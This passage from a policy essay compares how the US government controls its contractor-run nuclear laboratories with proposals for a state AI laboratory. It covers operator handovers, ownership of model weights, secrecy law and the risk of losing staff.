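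NNSA spaces out the competitions because bidders struggle to find people who can run such unusual sites, and holding several competitions at once makes this harder. The agency also believes that a longer contract helps an operator keep its senior team and finish long construction projects. This is reasonable, but NNSA is also conceding that the government depends on a small group of companies and people. If a site goes twenty years without a competition, rivals have little reason to keep a team ready, and officials lose practice at judging bids. GAO has asked NNSA to document more consistently what it learns from planning its competitions, according to Exchange Monitor's *GAO says more work needed on DOE procurements*.

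The newer contracts preserve some government leverage. At Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles and dismantles warheads, the operator received a five-year contract with three five-year options, so NNSA can decline to extend it rather than having to end it early. At Livermore, NNSA extended the contract without competition and then listed the operator's signing of the extension among its achievements for the year.

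### The rules DOE dropped in 2026

In August 2026 DOE loosened its supervision of the laboratories without replacing any operator. Its 13 August announcement, *Energy Department Modernizes National Laboratory Operations* (2026), promised to give scientists more time for research while keeping "rigorous safety and security standards". According to Berkeley Lab's *Modernizing DOE Operating Directives Initiative* (2026), the department revised or cancelled about 58 directives in the first phase, 34 of them in Berkeley's contract.

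Laboratory leaders contributed to the changes. According to Fox News, Energy Secretary Chris Wright had earlier met the leaders of all seventeen laboratories and issued an order with the fixes they most often requested. DOE consulted them again on the new directives. This could be evidence that the laboratories influence DOE, or DOE may simply have finally taken advice it had been getting for decades, but in both cases the operators could not drop the rules themselves.

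The most important change for oversight limits the Office of Enterprise Assessments, which inspects safety and security independently of the officials who manage the sites. DOE's *Independent Oversight Program* (2026) bars the office from repeating an assessment that someone else made in the previous twelve months or plans to make in the next twelve, and from duplicating work that is "subject to Contractor Assurance Systems". Read literally, the second restriction could rule out a great deal, because operators are supposed to check nearly everything they do. Yet the same order tells inspectors to evaluate those systems and lets them pursue serious doubts about an earlier assessment. They can still stage mock attacks and run unannounced tests, and they must give the highest priority to dangerous nuclear work and the most valuable secrets. The effect will depend on how the office interprets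 the order. If it defers to operators' checks, it will rely on systems that DOE still has no agreed way to judge.

Security rules also changed when DOE's *Safeguards and Security Program* (2026) replaced eight orders with one. Each operator now writes a security plan for its site, covering matters such as locks, barriers and vaults, and a federal official must approve it. Operators' employees may approve some details, such as how guards store their ammunition, but only a federal official can accept a security risk. An approved plan has the force of a DOE order, so the department can fine an operator that breaks the plan's rules for protecting classified information.

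The new order gives operators some say in how to guard secrets, but not in what counts as secret. The rules on that remain in the Atomic Energy Act, Part 1045 and an existing DOE order on identifying classified information. DOE also reissued its controls on information about the features that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon, in *Protection of Use Control Vulnerabilities and Designs* (2026).

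A cancelled directive stays in force at a laboratory until the contracting officer amends the contract. Fermilab's *FFDG Prime Contract Appendix I Section J9* lists eight orders removed from its contract on 18 August. The new security order had replaced four of them. The other four covered safety and environmental reporting, reports of accidents and other incidents, technical standards, and the handling of staff disagreements over safety. The list shows no direct replacements for these, although other rules may still require some of the same reports. Fermilab has no weapons work, so the changes at Los Alamos may differ. At the naval laboratories, the director of Naval Reactors decides how to apply the new security and inspection orders.

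It is too early to know whether the changes will save time or cause accidents, and the government may not find out. GAO reviewed reforms at NNSA and found that NNSA was not monitoring their effects on high-risk areas or on the potential for fraud and waste.

### Can the laboratories be reformed?

Some critics think better rules will not be enough. In *Debate* (Recht, Reinhardt and Cabana, 2026), Jordi Cabana argues that the national laboratories already fill a gap in American science because they can take on research that is too complex for a single professor's grant and too risky for a company. Dan Recht and Ben Reinhardt reply that this describes what the laboratories are supposed to do, and that real reform will come only through competition from new institutions. The debate's editor thinks the White House's *Science* (2026), a report on research policy, also leans towards new institutions.

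Recht and Reinhardt focus mainly on control, noting that a laboratory director answers to the operator, which can dismiss the director, to DOE's local office, which enforces the rules, and to the DOE offices that pay for the work. A researcher who wants to start a company around their own invention must satisfy the laboratory, the operator and several layers of DOE. The law also limits research that laboratories choose for themselves to about 6 percent of their budgets. Such research totaled about $1 billion across all the laboratories in 2025. DOE's *Laboratory Directed Research and Development* (2026), one of the August orders, offers directors "broad flexibility" in running this research, but a DOE order cannot lift the legal limit.

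This is good evidence that supervision is cumbersome, but weaker evidence that the laboratories cannot be reformed. Several of the obstacles are rules that DOE could change, as it did in August. The remedy is also better suited to open science than to weapons research. Recht and Reinhardt accept that the laboratories do security research too sensitive for any other organisation, and a new institute could hardly compete with Los Alamos for that work. Livermore can compete with Los Alamos, and NNSA officials who doubt what one laboratory's designers tell them can at least ask the other's.

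## Who has proposed a state AI laboratory, and on what model?

Several American organisations have proposed that the government fund, supervise or run a large AI project, but none has proposed copying the Los Alamos model. The plan from the consultancy Gladstone AI comes closest. It would put the work at new secure sites, probably under the Department of Energy, and let private investors share the profits. At the weapons laboratories, the government owns powerful computers that run AI, but companies own the most capable models.

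A government that only uses AI controls much less than one that builds it. A weapons laboratory can run a company's model much as it runs any other licensed software. Building a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, requires training it on a huge number of chips. Training produces the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, and anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model.

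### A Manhattan Project for AI

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for "a Manhattan Project-like program" to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as people at every kind of mental work. This was the first of 32 recommendations in its *2024 Executive Summary* (2024). The commission suggested that Congress authorise and fund multiyear contracts between the executive branch and leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. It also suggested that the Secretary of Defense give AI equipment a "DX" rating, the highest priority in defence purchasing, so that suppliers must fill those orders first.

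Despite its Manhattan Project label, the US commission's proposal looks more like buying from suppliers than like wartime Los Alamos, where the army owned the site and the equipment. Tong reported for Reuters, in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, that the commission stressed public-private partnerships but offered no specific investment strategies. The commission did not specify who would own the data centres or the weights, who would employ the researchers, or whether the work would be secret. If companies did the work in their own buildings under ordinary contracts, the government would get only what those contracts gave it.

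The Special Competitive Studies Project's *Memorandum for President-Elect Trump’s Transition Team* also urged "moonshot" programmes for AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. In both cases the comparison seems to be mainly about speed and money.

### A secure project under the Department of Energy

Harris and Harris (2025), who run Gladstone AI, spent a year studying how the government might back a project to build superintelligence, which they define as AI significantly more capable than humans at all tasks. They interviewed more than 100 people, including AI researchers, intelligence professionals and former special forces operators. *America's Superintelligence Project* describes how a partnership might work, though they did not choose between nationalising the AI companies, hiring them and offering them incentives.

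Harris and Harris concluded that if a single department oversaw the project, it would probably have to be DOE, which knows about supercomputers, security and large infrastructure. But most of the energy, defence and security specialists they interviewed, including some who worked for the government, doubted that the government could run such a project day to day. Harris and Harris would therefore limit the department to high-level supervision, with close monitoring of security, the chain of command and whether people could control the AI. As one option, they mention DOE paying a group of FFRDCs to do the overseeing. The AI companies would supply the technical expertise.

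This division of roles is close to that of a GOCO laboratory, but the financing is very different. Harris and Harris cite a forecast that the largest cloud companies would spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, mostly for AI, and they expected a secure national project to cost significantly more than that each year. By comparison, NNSA committed $32.1 billion to Triad's Los Alamos contract over more than seven years. Harris and Harris wanted private investors to keep funding more capable models and to receive the profits from any model the project could safely sell. The government would pay for security, oversight and research on controlling AI, which they thought investors would neglect.

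Triad earns a fee and has almost no stake in what Los Alamos produces, but the investors in this project would have a claim on its results and might resist a decision to keep a valuable model secret. Harris and Harris acknowledge a related danger, that the companies might gain too much influence over their regulators if they merged their work and divided the revenue according to their market value.

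The project would be highly secret. Harris and Harris wanted new data centres far from cities, because several teams studying existing ones had provisionally concluded that they could not be made secure enough. Cleared contractors would staff the sites, though the government would not necessarily have cleared them itself. Harris and Harris think official clearances take far too long and that good private background checks would be faster and better. DOE decides who may see secrets at the weapons laboratories, so relying on private checks would give up one of the government's strongest powers over an operator.

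They argue for urgency by asserting that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI laboratory. This is hard to check because many of their sources are anonymous and they redacted parts of the evidence. Their advice on organisation depends less on that claim, since a government might want a secure laboratory even if the spying were less widespread.

### A project under direct government control

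*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers what would happen if the government brought all AGI development into a single project under its direct control, without taking a position on whether this is likely or desirable. It proposes a board of technical experts with legal authority from Congress to approve or refuse major steps, such as training a new model or giving an AI system wider permissions. An internal audit team and a separate risk-monitoring team would check the work.

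Naval Reactors is probably the closest existing arrangement, although it has a single director and this board would share leadership with executive branch officials.

The government might be able to decide what AI companies build while leaving them in private ownership. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the President might use the Defense Production Act, a law on supplying national defence, to make companies accept government contracts. The same law might let the President direct scarce computing power to the project, so that nobody else could train a frontier model. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that this use of the law is contested, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts. The paper does not specify who would employ the researchers or own the model's weights, but it calls for a plan in case someone steals the weights.

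### An open laboratory for testing AI

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a new federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) under the Department of Commerce. It would test AI models, develop technical standards, look for security risks and advise on export controls. Its researchers could publish, and only some would need clearances, for example to test whether a model could leak particular secrets.

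The federation chose this form to avoid civil-service pay and hiring rules, much the same reason the Atomic Energy Commission kept its wartime contractors. It estimates that new PhDs who join AI companies often earn twice the pay cap for most government workers, and that senior researchers earn at least five times the cap. An FFRDC could pay more than the civil service, though probably not as much as AI companies. The federation hopes the freedom to publish would make up for some of the difference, since some senior researchers have already looked for university jobs at much lower salaries.

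Commerce would choose an outside organisation to run the laboratory and employ its staff. The budget would cover buying chips or renting computing power, but the proposal leaves open who would own the site and equipment. The laboratory would mostly study models that others had already trained, so their developers would keep the weights. It might also train small models of its own.

The federation says a prototype with dozens of staff might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. For the full version, it points to the Software Engineering Institute, a defence FFRDC with about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million. Either would be far too small to build frontier models, but could give officials some independent knowledge of what companies are selling. Recent FFRDCs have taken about 18 months to set up, which is long given how quickly AI changes.

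| Proposal | Site and chips | Weights | Staff | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project-like programme, 2024 | Owner not specified | Owner not specified | Employer not specified | Not specified |
| Superintelligence project, 2025 | New secure sites, owner not specified | Owner not specified; investors would profit from some models | Company researchers and vetted contractors | Mostly secret, with some models on sale |
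| Centralised AGI project, 2025 | Government control, owner not specified | Government control, owner not specified | Employer not specified | Protected against theft; classification not specified |
| National AI Laboratory | Federal money to buy or rent chips, owner not specified | Mostly stay with the companies | Outside organisation | Mostly open |

The most important gap is who owns the weights. Before Triad took over, its contract settled who owned the laboratory's software. An AI laboratory would need a similar agreement before companies brought in models they had already paid to train.

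### Control without a laboratory

The government may be able to get the control it wants without its own laboratory. It could impose security rules on AI companies, put inspectors inside them, restrict who may work on or buy a model, classify some research, decide who gets scarce chips, and buy shares in the companies. Officials might adopt a few of these measures at a time as they became more worried, until it was hard to tell whether the government was regulating the companies or running them.

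Partial government control seems more likely than a complete takeover. The largest AI developers are worth enormous sums, and some have built their AI into everything else they sell, so buying or seizing them would be expensive and provoke long legal fights. Officials also care more about some uses of AI, such as hacking and weapons design, than about owning a company's customer-service software. These obstacles would probably matter much less if the government came to see AI as a threat on the scale of a major war. Even then, it could direct the companies' work and impose secrecy while leaving them privately owned.

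Adam Thierer objects to both strong and mild forms of government control. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he argues that people discover which ideas work through competition between companies. If the government owned part of the industry, officials would have to choose which companies to support and which technical approaches to develop. He would rather address the risks through broad taxes or generally applicable regulations.

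Thierer was responding to Senator Bernie Sanders's argument that the government should own half of the large AI companies, and to reports that administration officials had held early talks with companies including OpenAI and Anthropic about taking shares or a portion of profits. Thierer's argument is strong against these plans, because they concern companies with many competitors and customers. It is weaker against a laboratory that only tests models, since that would not replace the market. A secret project that took most of the available chips would be much closer to what he fears.

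The debate intensified in autumn 2026, but official action remained mostly voluntary. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to slow down, and that OpenAI suspended training of its strongest models. On 29 September, leading AI executives signed an accord with President Trump on the safety of frontier models. Republican senators blocked attempts to speed two AI safety bills through Congress.

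Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compared AI to a weapon of mass destruction and wanted it out of private hands. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argued that nuclear analogies were leading AI policy astray. Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, thought Congress and the President were far from agreeing on the government's role, and proposed a bipartisan commission to work it out. She also wanted immediate measures that the government could require without owning the companies, such as independent reviewers inside them.

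### What the government already has

The largest official programme is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order on 24 November 2025. The order directs DOE and its laboratories to build a platform combining the government's scientific data, and it invites companies and universities to contribute their AI, according to Fortune (2025). The platform will also use federal supercomputers. *A National AI Platform Takes Shape* (Szewczyk and Mechling, 2025) notes that the White House compared the mission's scale and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. But the mission's purpose is to speed up research with AI, and the order does not set up a secret laboratory to build frontier models.

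The government owns the DOE laboratories' supercomputers and much of their data. Ownership of what companies bring, or develop jointly with the laboratories, depends on agreements that the order required DOE to draw up. The technology blog Fanatical Futurist (2025) points out that these agreements were to cover model sharing, intellectual property and licensing, and that the order did not guarantee companies access to the platform or public money for training their models. The Substack newsletter The X Project reports that by mid-2026 the mission had a platform strategy, a public-private consortium, early plans for supercomputers and a partnership with Japan.

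The U.S. Department of Energy has also planned to build some models itself. Its *Artificial Intelligence & Technology Office* describes a "Scientific Superintelligence" laboratory that would gather data from all seventeen national laboratories and train models for particular scientific fields. The department intended to release the models as open source, so owning the weights would give it little control over who used them. Training the models on secret weapons data would risk releasing Restricted Data.

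The weapons laboratories already use commercial AI on their own machines. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer with Nvidia chips, for researchers from Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia. Los Alamos later moved Venado to a classified network. Livermore's El Capitan supercomputer also runs on a classified network. In October 2025 Los Alamos announced two more supercomputers from Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Nvidia, Mission for classified weapons work and Vision for unclassified research.

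Ownership of such a system is divided. The government owns the building and the computer, and Triad's employees run them. OpenAI developed its model at its own expense, so installing a copy at Los Alamos would not by itself make the weights government property. The secrets researchers enter into the model still belong to the government. If the model helped them design a new weapon, the design would be Restricted Data from the start, even though a private company had built the model.

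This arrangement gives the government firm control over what happens on its own machines, but not over how OpenAI trains its next model or who else may use it. Los Alamos would need different skills and far more computing power to build a rival model, so for now a weapons laboratory that wants a better frontier model has to get it from a company. Harris and Harris, who favoured DOE as overseer, conceded that the department had limited experience with the kind of supercomputers used to train modern AI.

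## Would a classified AI laboratory stay under state control?

If the government built a secret AI laboratory and later replaced the company running it, it could probably keep the site, the chips and the classified files. Keeping the researchers would be harder, and current law would not stop other companies from making the same discoveries. No such laboratory has changed operators yet, so this answer is an inference from the nuclear record and from how the AI industry works now.

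Six conditions have helped the government keep control of its nuclear laboratories. The table compares them with two possible starting points for AI, a laboratory that the state builds and an existing company that it takes over. The entries for AI are judgements.

| Condition | Nuclear laboratories | AI laboratory the state builds | AI company the state takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| A secrecy law covers the subject, whoever works on it | Yes | No, though officials could classify the laboratory's own work | No, and former staff already know much of the company's work |
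| The state has title to the site and results | Yes | Yes, except perhaps for models based on a company's own | Yes, after an expensive purchase or a legal fight |
| The state is the only customer | Yes, for weapons and naval reactors | Possible, at a high cost | No, unless it gives up the company's existing customers |
| Staff stay when their employer changes | Mostly | Doubtful | Doubtful, especially if they oppose the takeover |
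| Rivals cannot easily reproduce the knowledge | Largely | No | No |
| The state can replace the operator | Yes, though few companies bid | Perhaps, from a handful of companies | Not at first, because the company is the laboratory |

### The gap in secrecy law

The Atomic Energy Act applies to a subject, so it covers nuclear research at private companies too. The best-known example is SILEX, a laser process for separating isotopes, but the Federation of American Scientists learned of others. A former head of the Department of Energy's classification office recalled that some of the laser-fusion technology at KMS Fusion, a private company, was secret in the early 1970s. In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission instructed "any person" working on isotope separation to report each process they had demonstrated, so that the commission could tell them what to keep secret. The commission could control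 this research without owning the laboratory or employing the scientists.

AI has no equivalent law. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, found that no agency has standing authority to classify sensitive AI research. They expect the courts to require a new act of Congress, because an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide questions of great economic or political importance. Officials can, however, classify a federal laboratory's own results, because the 2009 executive order on ordinary classified information covers information produced for the government. They could therefore classify a training method that the laboratory discovered, but a company that discovered the same method independently could still publish it.

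The Atomic Energy Act applies to a small part of AI. Princeton CITP's *AI “Born Secret”?* argues that a model whose output explains how to build a nuclear bomb may be communicating Restricted Data, even if it assembled the explanation from public sources. This argument would not extend to a better way to train the model, because that is not nuclear information.

Congress could write a similar law for AI, but Mark and Scher think it would face a serious First Amendment challenge. To defend a ban on publishing AI research, the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

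Mark and Scher think that weights would probably get less First Amendment protection than algorithms. They rely partly on *Bernstein*, a 1990s case about an encryption program, in which an appeals court distinguished code that people read from code that only instructs a machine. Engineers share ideas by discussing algorithms, but they don't read a model's weights for that purpose. The Supreme Court has not settled the question. If Mark and Scher are right, the government could more easily stop a company from releasing a model than stop a researcher from explaining how to train one, even though the explanation might be more useful to a rival with plenty of chips.

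A new agency would also have to work fast. Under the ordinary procedure, White House officials can take up to 90 days to review a proposed rule and another 90 to review the final version, with at least a month of public comment in between. By then the rule might describe outdated models. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt AI secrecy rules from much of this procedure.

Export controls are the government's closest substitute. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic disabled two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all customers after a government directive ordered it to suspend access by foreign nationals, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The restriction was temporary. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* reports that officials, intelligence agencies and cloud companies seem to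 have improvised the decision, and that it remained unclear who had the authority to make it.

The directive shows that the government can interrupt the sale of a model, but it does not make the underlying research secret. Export controls are also of little use once a developer has published a model. The government's January 2025 rules created the first export category for model weights but exempted published weights. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an analysis of those rules, argues that nobody can meaningfully control weights after publication.

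### Money, rivals and staff

A state AI laboratory would start alongside a large private industry that owns the leading models and most of what is needed to build them, whereas no commercial atomic bomb industry existed when the army built Los Alamos. The essay *Soft Nationalization* estimates that the AI industry has more than $1 trillion in private funding and involves tens of thousands of people. It concludes that talk of a new Manhattan Project is unrealistic.

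Sales also help AI companies improve their models, as the blogger jhallard, who did technical work at one of the leading companies for a few years, explains in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*. People choose the best models, and their use produces feedback that helps train the next one. The revenue makes it easier to raise money for more chips and researchers. A secret laboratory with one customer would get little of this feedback and none of the revenue. The government could pay the full cost itself or let the operator sell some of the results, as the buyers of USEC and QinetiQ could. But commercial customers would then compete with the government for the laboratory's attention.

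This pressure already affects the weapons laboratories when they use companies' models. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships* observes that commercial incentives have shaped frontier AI more than strategic interests have. It also warns that these partnerships move sensitive data through more organisations, some less secure than others.

In early 2026 jhallard estimated that the best American AI companies were about seven months ahead of their Chinese competitors. The best open-weight models, which anyone can run because their developers publish the weights, are Chinese and still some months behind the leaders. In jhallard's view, a model the government obtained today would fall behind the frontier within three months, and within a year it might be worse than what a skilled hobbyist could run at home. These are an insider's rough figures, but the state's lead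 would be short even if they were doubled.

Nuclear secrets keep their value for much longer than AI secrets. A bomb design from decades ago would still help a country that had none, but the country would also need plutonium or enriched uranium to use it. Mark and Scher point out that AI development requires far less physical equipment. Training a frontier model takes a huge number of chips, so controlling chips could slow a rival down, but running a copied model takes many fewer.

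Researchers can leave easily too. Unlike nuclear weapons designers, AI researchers have many employers to choose from. California, where much of the industry is based, does not let companies enforce noncompete agreements. According to jhallard, many of the most valuable researchers are already rich and care more about the purpose of the work and the people they do it with than about another million dollars.

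High pay may not be enough to replace a team that has left. Meta hired leading researchers from its rivals with pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars, but it had still not rejoined the leaders when jhallard wrote in 2026. This is one company's experience, and poor management could explain it just as well as the loss of chemistry between colleagues. But the government would probably pay less than Meta and would have to exclude people who could not get a clearance, and many researchers at the leading companies are in the United States on visas.

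### A handover after five years

Suppose the government opens a federal AI laboratory in 2028. A subsidiary of company A runs it under a contract like Triad's at Los Alamos, and a subsidiary of company B wins the contract when it is rebid in 2033. The outcomes in this example are inferences from NNSA's current contract terms.

The laboratory would stay in the same building when company B takes over from company A. If the government owns the land, B needs only the keys and an agreed inventory. If the laboratory rents space in one of A's data centres, the lease can pass to B's subsidiary, but A, the losing bidder, would then be the landlord. A would know the site in detail and might be reluctant to help a competitor move in.

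The government also keeps any chips that the laboratory has bought. Five-year-old chips might be too slow for the next model, so owning them could matter less than the right to buy new ones. The government has less control over rented computing power. If the laboratory used A's cloud service, the government would have only the rights in the service agreement, and moving the work elsewhere could take months.

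Training data would come from several places. The government owned the weapons test results, intelligence reports and other official records before the laboratory opened, and it also owns data that the laboratory's staff produced under the contract. Books and articles licensed from a publisher pass to company B only if A negotiated a licence that allows it. Conversations with users of A's commercial products are unlikely to pass to B, even if A used them to build the model it brought to the laboratory.

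Code that the staff wrote for the laboratory stays there, as it would at Los Alamos. But if the staff trained models with software that company A had developed for its own business, company B might receive all the experiments without the right to use the program that ran them. Rewriting that program would take time, and small differences from the original could change the results.

Company B offers all the staff the same job at the same pay, as Bechtel did at Knolls, but company A can offer them work on its next commercial model. Suppose forty people really understand how the laboratory trains its largest models, and fifteen go back to A. Their notes stay behind, but they never wrote down some of what they know about why one training run worked and another failed, and B may have to learn it again.

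Company A could also use some of the laboratory's results in its own business, as Triad's contract allows within limits. At Los Alamos, the Atomic Energy Act removes most of the commercial value of that right. But Company A could use an unclassified AI training method, developed with government money, directly in its next product.

### Who would own the adapted model

The longest argument would probably be over who owns the weights. If the laboratory trains a model from scratch, with government money on government chips, the data clause gives the weights to the government. But a laboratory in a hurry would more likely start with company A's commercial model and train it further on secret data.

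Triad's contract allows the government to modify software that a company developed at private expense. The company's restrictions then cover only "the portions of the derivative software consisting of the restricted computer software". For an ordinary program, lawyers can apply this rule by comparing the old files with the new ones. But further training can change nearly every weight in an AI model by a small amount, so there may be no way to separate the company's portion from the government's changes.

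Company A could argue that the adapted model is still its own, with some extra training, because the definition of restricted software includes "minor modifications" of a private program. The government could reply that these weights did not exist before the contract, so the laboratory first produced them. Both arguments seem reasonable, and the answer might depend on how much the training changed the model. The basic clause dates from 2000, long before anyone had to apply it to a model of this kind.

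The laboratory could avoid part of the problem by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small add-on. The government would then own the add-on, but it would be useless without the original weights, which company A would own.

Weights may not count as software. The contract defines software mainly as instructions that make a computer do something, and it treats a database, a collection of data for a computer to process, as technical data. Weights partly fit both definitions. The classification would affect company B, because other contractors in the same government programme may use a company's protected technical data in their work, though not for manufacturing. The rules for protected software mention only certain service contractors, and B would have to show that it was one of them.

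The contract gives the government a licence to the operator's protected software, but the operator would be A's subsidiary, and the original model would probably belong to A itself. The government would therefore need a separate promise from A.

Still, if the government's licence covered the model, the laboratory could go on running it on the same computers. Company A might own rights in the adapted weights, but it probably could not take them away, because officials would classify a model that might reveal its secret training data. In practice, the dispute would be about whether company B could copy and improve the model, and how much the government would have to pay for that.

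The government dealt with a similar problem at Bettis through its option to buy Westinghouse's land. A laboratory contract could include a fixed-price option on the original model, with the right to pass it to the next operator. Unlike land, however, a model does not keep its value. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier on Security, 2026) points out that frontier models depreciate within months as newer ones appear. By 2033 company B would probably want to start from its own latest model, and the government would face the same question again with a different company.

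### If the state took over a company

A takeover would settle that question, because the government would get the original model along with everything else the company owned, but most of the other conditions would be worse. The Cairo Review expects the government to avoid the legal difficulties of taking over a healthy company by leaving the companies in private hands and tightening its supervision until they resemble defence contractors. An executive order of June 2026 fits this forecast, since it set up a voluntary 30-day period for officials to examine new models before release, without requiring a licence. Secure government units inside AI companies would be different again, because the company would still own the laboratory.

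A company in financial trouble would be easier to take over because the price would be lower and fewer shareholders would fight the deal. Schneier on Security suggests that if investors reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the government should turn them into national laboratories under democratic control. However, the best researchers might already have left, and the government might inherit billions of dollars in computing contracts that the company signed when it expected to keep growing.

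The government would then need an operator. If it left the old managers in charge, it would own the company but have nobody ready to replace them. Sandia is a better model, because its staff stayed with the same employer when that employer's owner changed in 1993. A government that took over an AI company could move the staff into a similar company and have different parent companies run it, which would let it replace the managers, though not the researchers.

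jhallard thinks that coercion could destroy what the government wanted to control. In a scenario about a company that resists government demands, senior researchers leave, the remaining staff work less hard, and investors and customers grow nervous. The government offers loans in return for seats on the board, and finally controls a company that is no longer at the frontier.

This is a thought experiment, and an AI company has so far fared better in a real dispute with the government. In February 2026 the Department of War, as the Pentagon now calls itself, threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic and then designated the company a supply-chain risk. The company did not collapse. By June, according to reports described in The Cairo Review, the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos model to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. But the government pressured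 Anthropic without taking it over, so the episode is weak evidence about whether researchers would stay after a seizure.

China may be a useful comparison, since its government can force companies to cooperate much more easily. The Cairo Review predicts that it will steer AI companies instead of seizing them, because a seized company could lose its best engineers and its freedom to experiment. If that is right, even a state with few legal obstacles has reasons to hesitate before seizing AI companies.

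### Why control might last

The best argument that state control would last is that secrecy and government ownership do not depend on the operator. If Company A left, the files would stay classified, the government would still own its chips, and the company's former employees would still face prosecution for revealing secrets. The nuclear laboratories changed operators repeatedly under much the same legal conditions, except that the Atomic Energy Act reaches further than the law that would apply to an AI laboratory.

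The laboratory might also have records that no rival could reproduce, such as the results of a thousand American nuclear tests or the contents of an intelligence archive. Other companies can discover a training method independently, but a model trained on these records could remain useful to the government even if its general abilities fell behind. jhallard accepts that for some military purposes reliability matters more than having the newest model.

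Automation could make the staff less important too. AI already writes most of the code at the leading companies and does a growing share of their research. jhallard thinks this weakens employees' power to resist the government. A company with 15 executives in charge of automated research is less fragile than one that depends on 200 researchers, and much more like the ordinary defence contractors that governments have long dealt with. In a state laboratory, more of the knowledge would be in code and records, which the government owns and can hand to the next operator. On this view, a handover in 2033 could be easier than one today.

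### Why it might not

The opposing argument is that the government would keep its property and its secrets, but that these might not be worth much. If rivals reached the same abilities in seven months, even a perfectly guarded model would give the state only a brief advantage. To stay ahead, the state would need an operator that could keep producing better models.

Few companies can run a classified AI laboratory. If the contractor had the best original model, the best researchers and the software the laboratory depended on, officials might extend its contract because replacing it would mean losing their lead. The National Nuclear Security Administration used a similar argument at Livermore. The contractor could then ask for a higher fee, looser rules or permission to sell more of the results, because the government would be afraid to use its right to dismiss it.

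Automation might deepen this dependence instead of ending it. If company A's own AI system did much of the laboratory's research, replacing A could mean losing the system as well as the people who understood it. Researchers can decide to stay and work for company B, but the laboratory can keep a licensed model only on terms its owner has agreed to. The optimistic view of automation therefore holds only if the government owns the AI that does the research, or has a lasting right to use it and pass it on to the next contractor.

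The commercial market would make these problems worse, because company A would have other customers and could stay in business without the laboratory. It might also have a better use for its staff. If the government asked for too much, the company could decline to bid, as potential bidders for Los Alamos did before the 2005 award.

The state seems likely to keep control of the laboratory's property and secrets, but not of the direction of its work. Officials could still choose the projects, but they would have less power to insist on them if the only capable operator objected.

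### The condition that matters most

Keeping the staff seems to be the most important condition for state control. The nuclear record supports this inference. When the operating company changed at Livermore, Knolls and Los Alamos, most of the staff kept working there. No handover has shown what happens to a government laboratory when its experts leave with the old operator. The other conditions might limit the damage, but a state that owned every chip and file would still have to find people, or AI systems, able to build the next model.

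The staff of the weapons laboratories stayed partly because the ban on a commercial weapons industry left them few other places to work. Congress could try to do the same in AI by banning private frontier research, so that researchers who wanted to do it in the United States would have to work for the government. The government would then have to close or absorb a trillion-dollar industry, defend the law against First Amendment challenges, and find a way to deal with researchers who moved abroad. Congress seems unlikely to pass such a law except in a severe crisis.

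A less drastic method would be to have different companies run two competing laboratories, like Los Alamos and Livermore. Officials could then check one operator's advice against the other's, and they would have an experienced replacement if one company failed or asked for too much. Researchers who disliked their employer could move to the other laboratory and keep their clearances. Two laboratories would cost nearly twice as much as one, and both companies might still prefer their commercial customers, but neither could claim to be the only one able to do the work.
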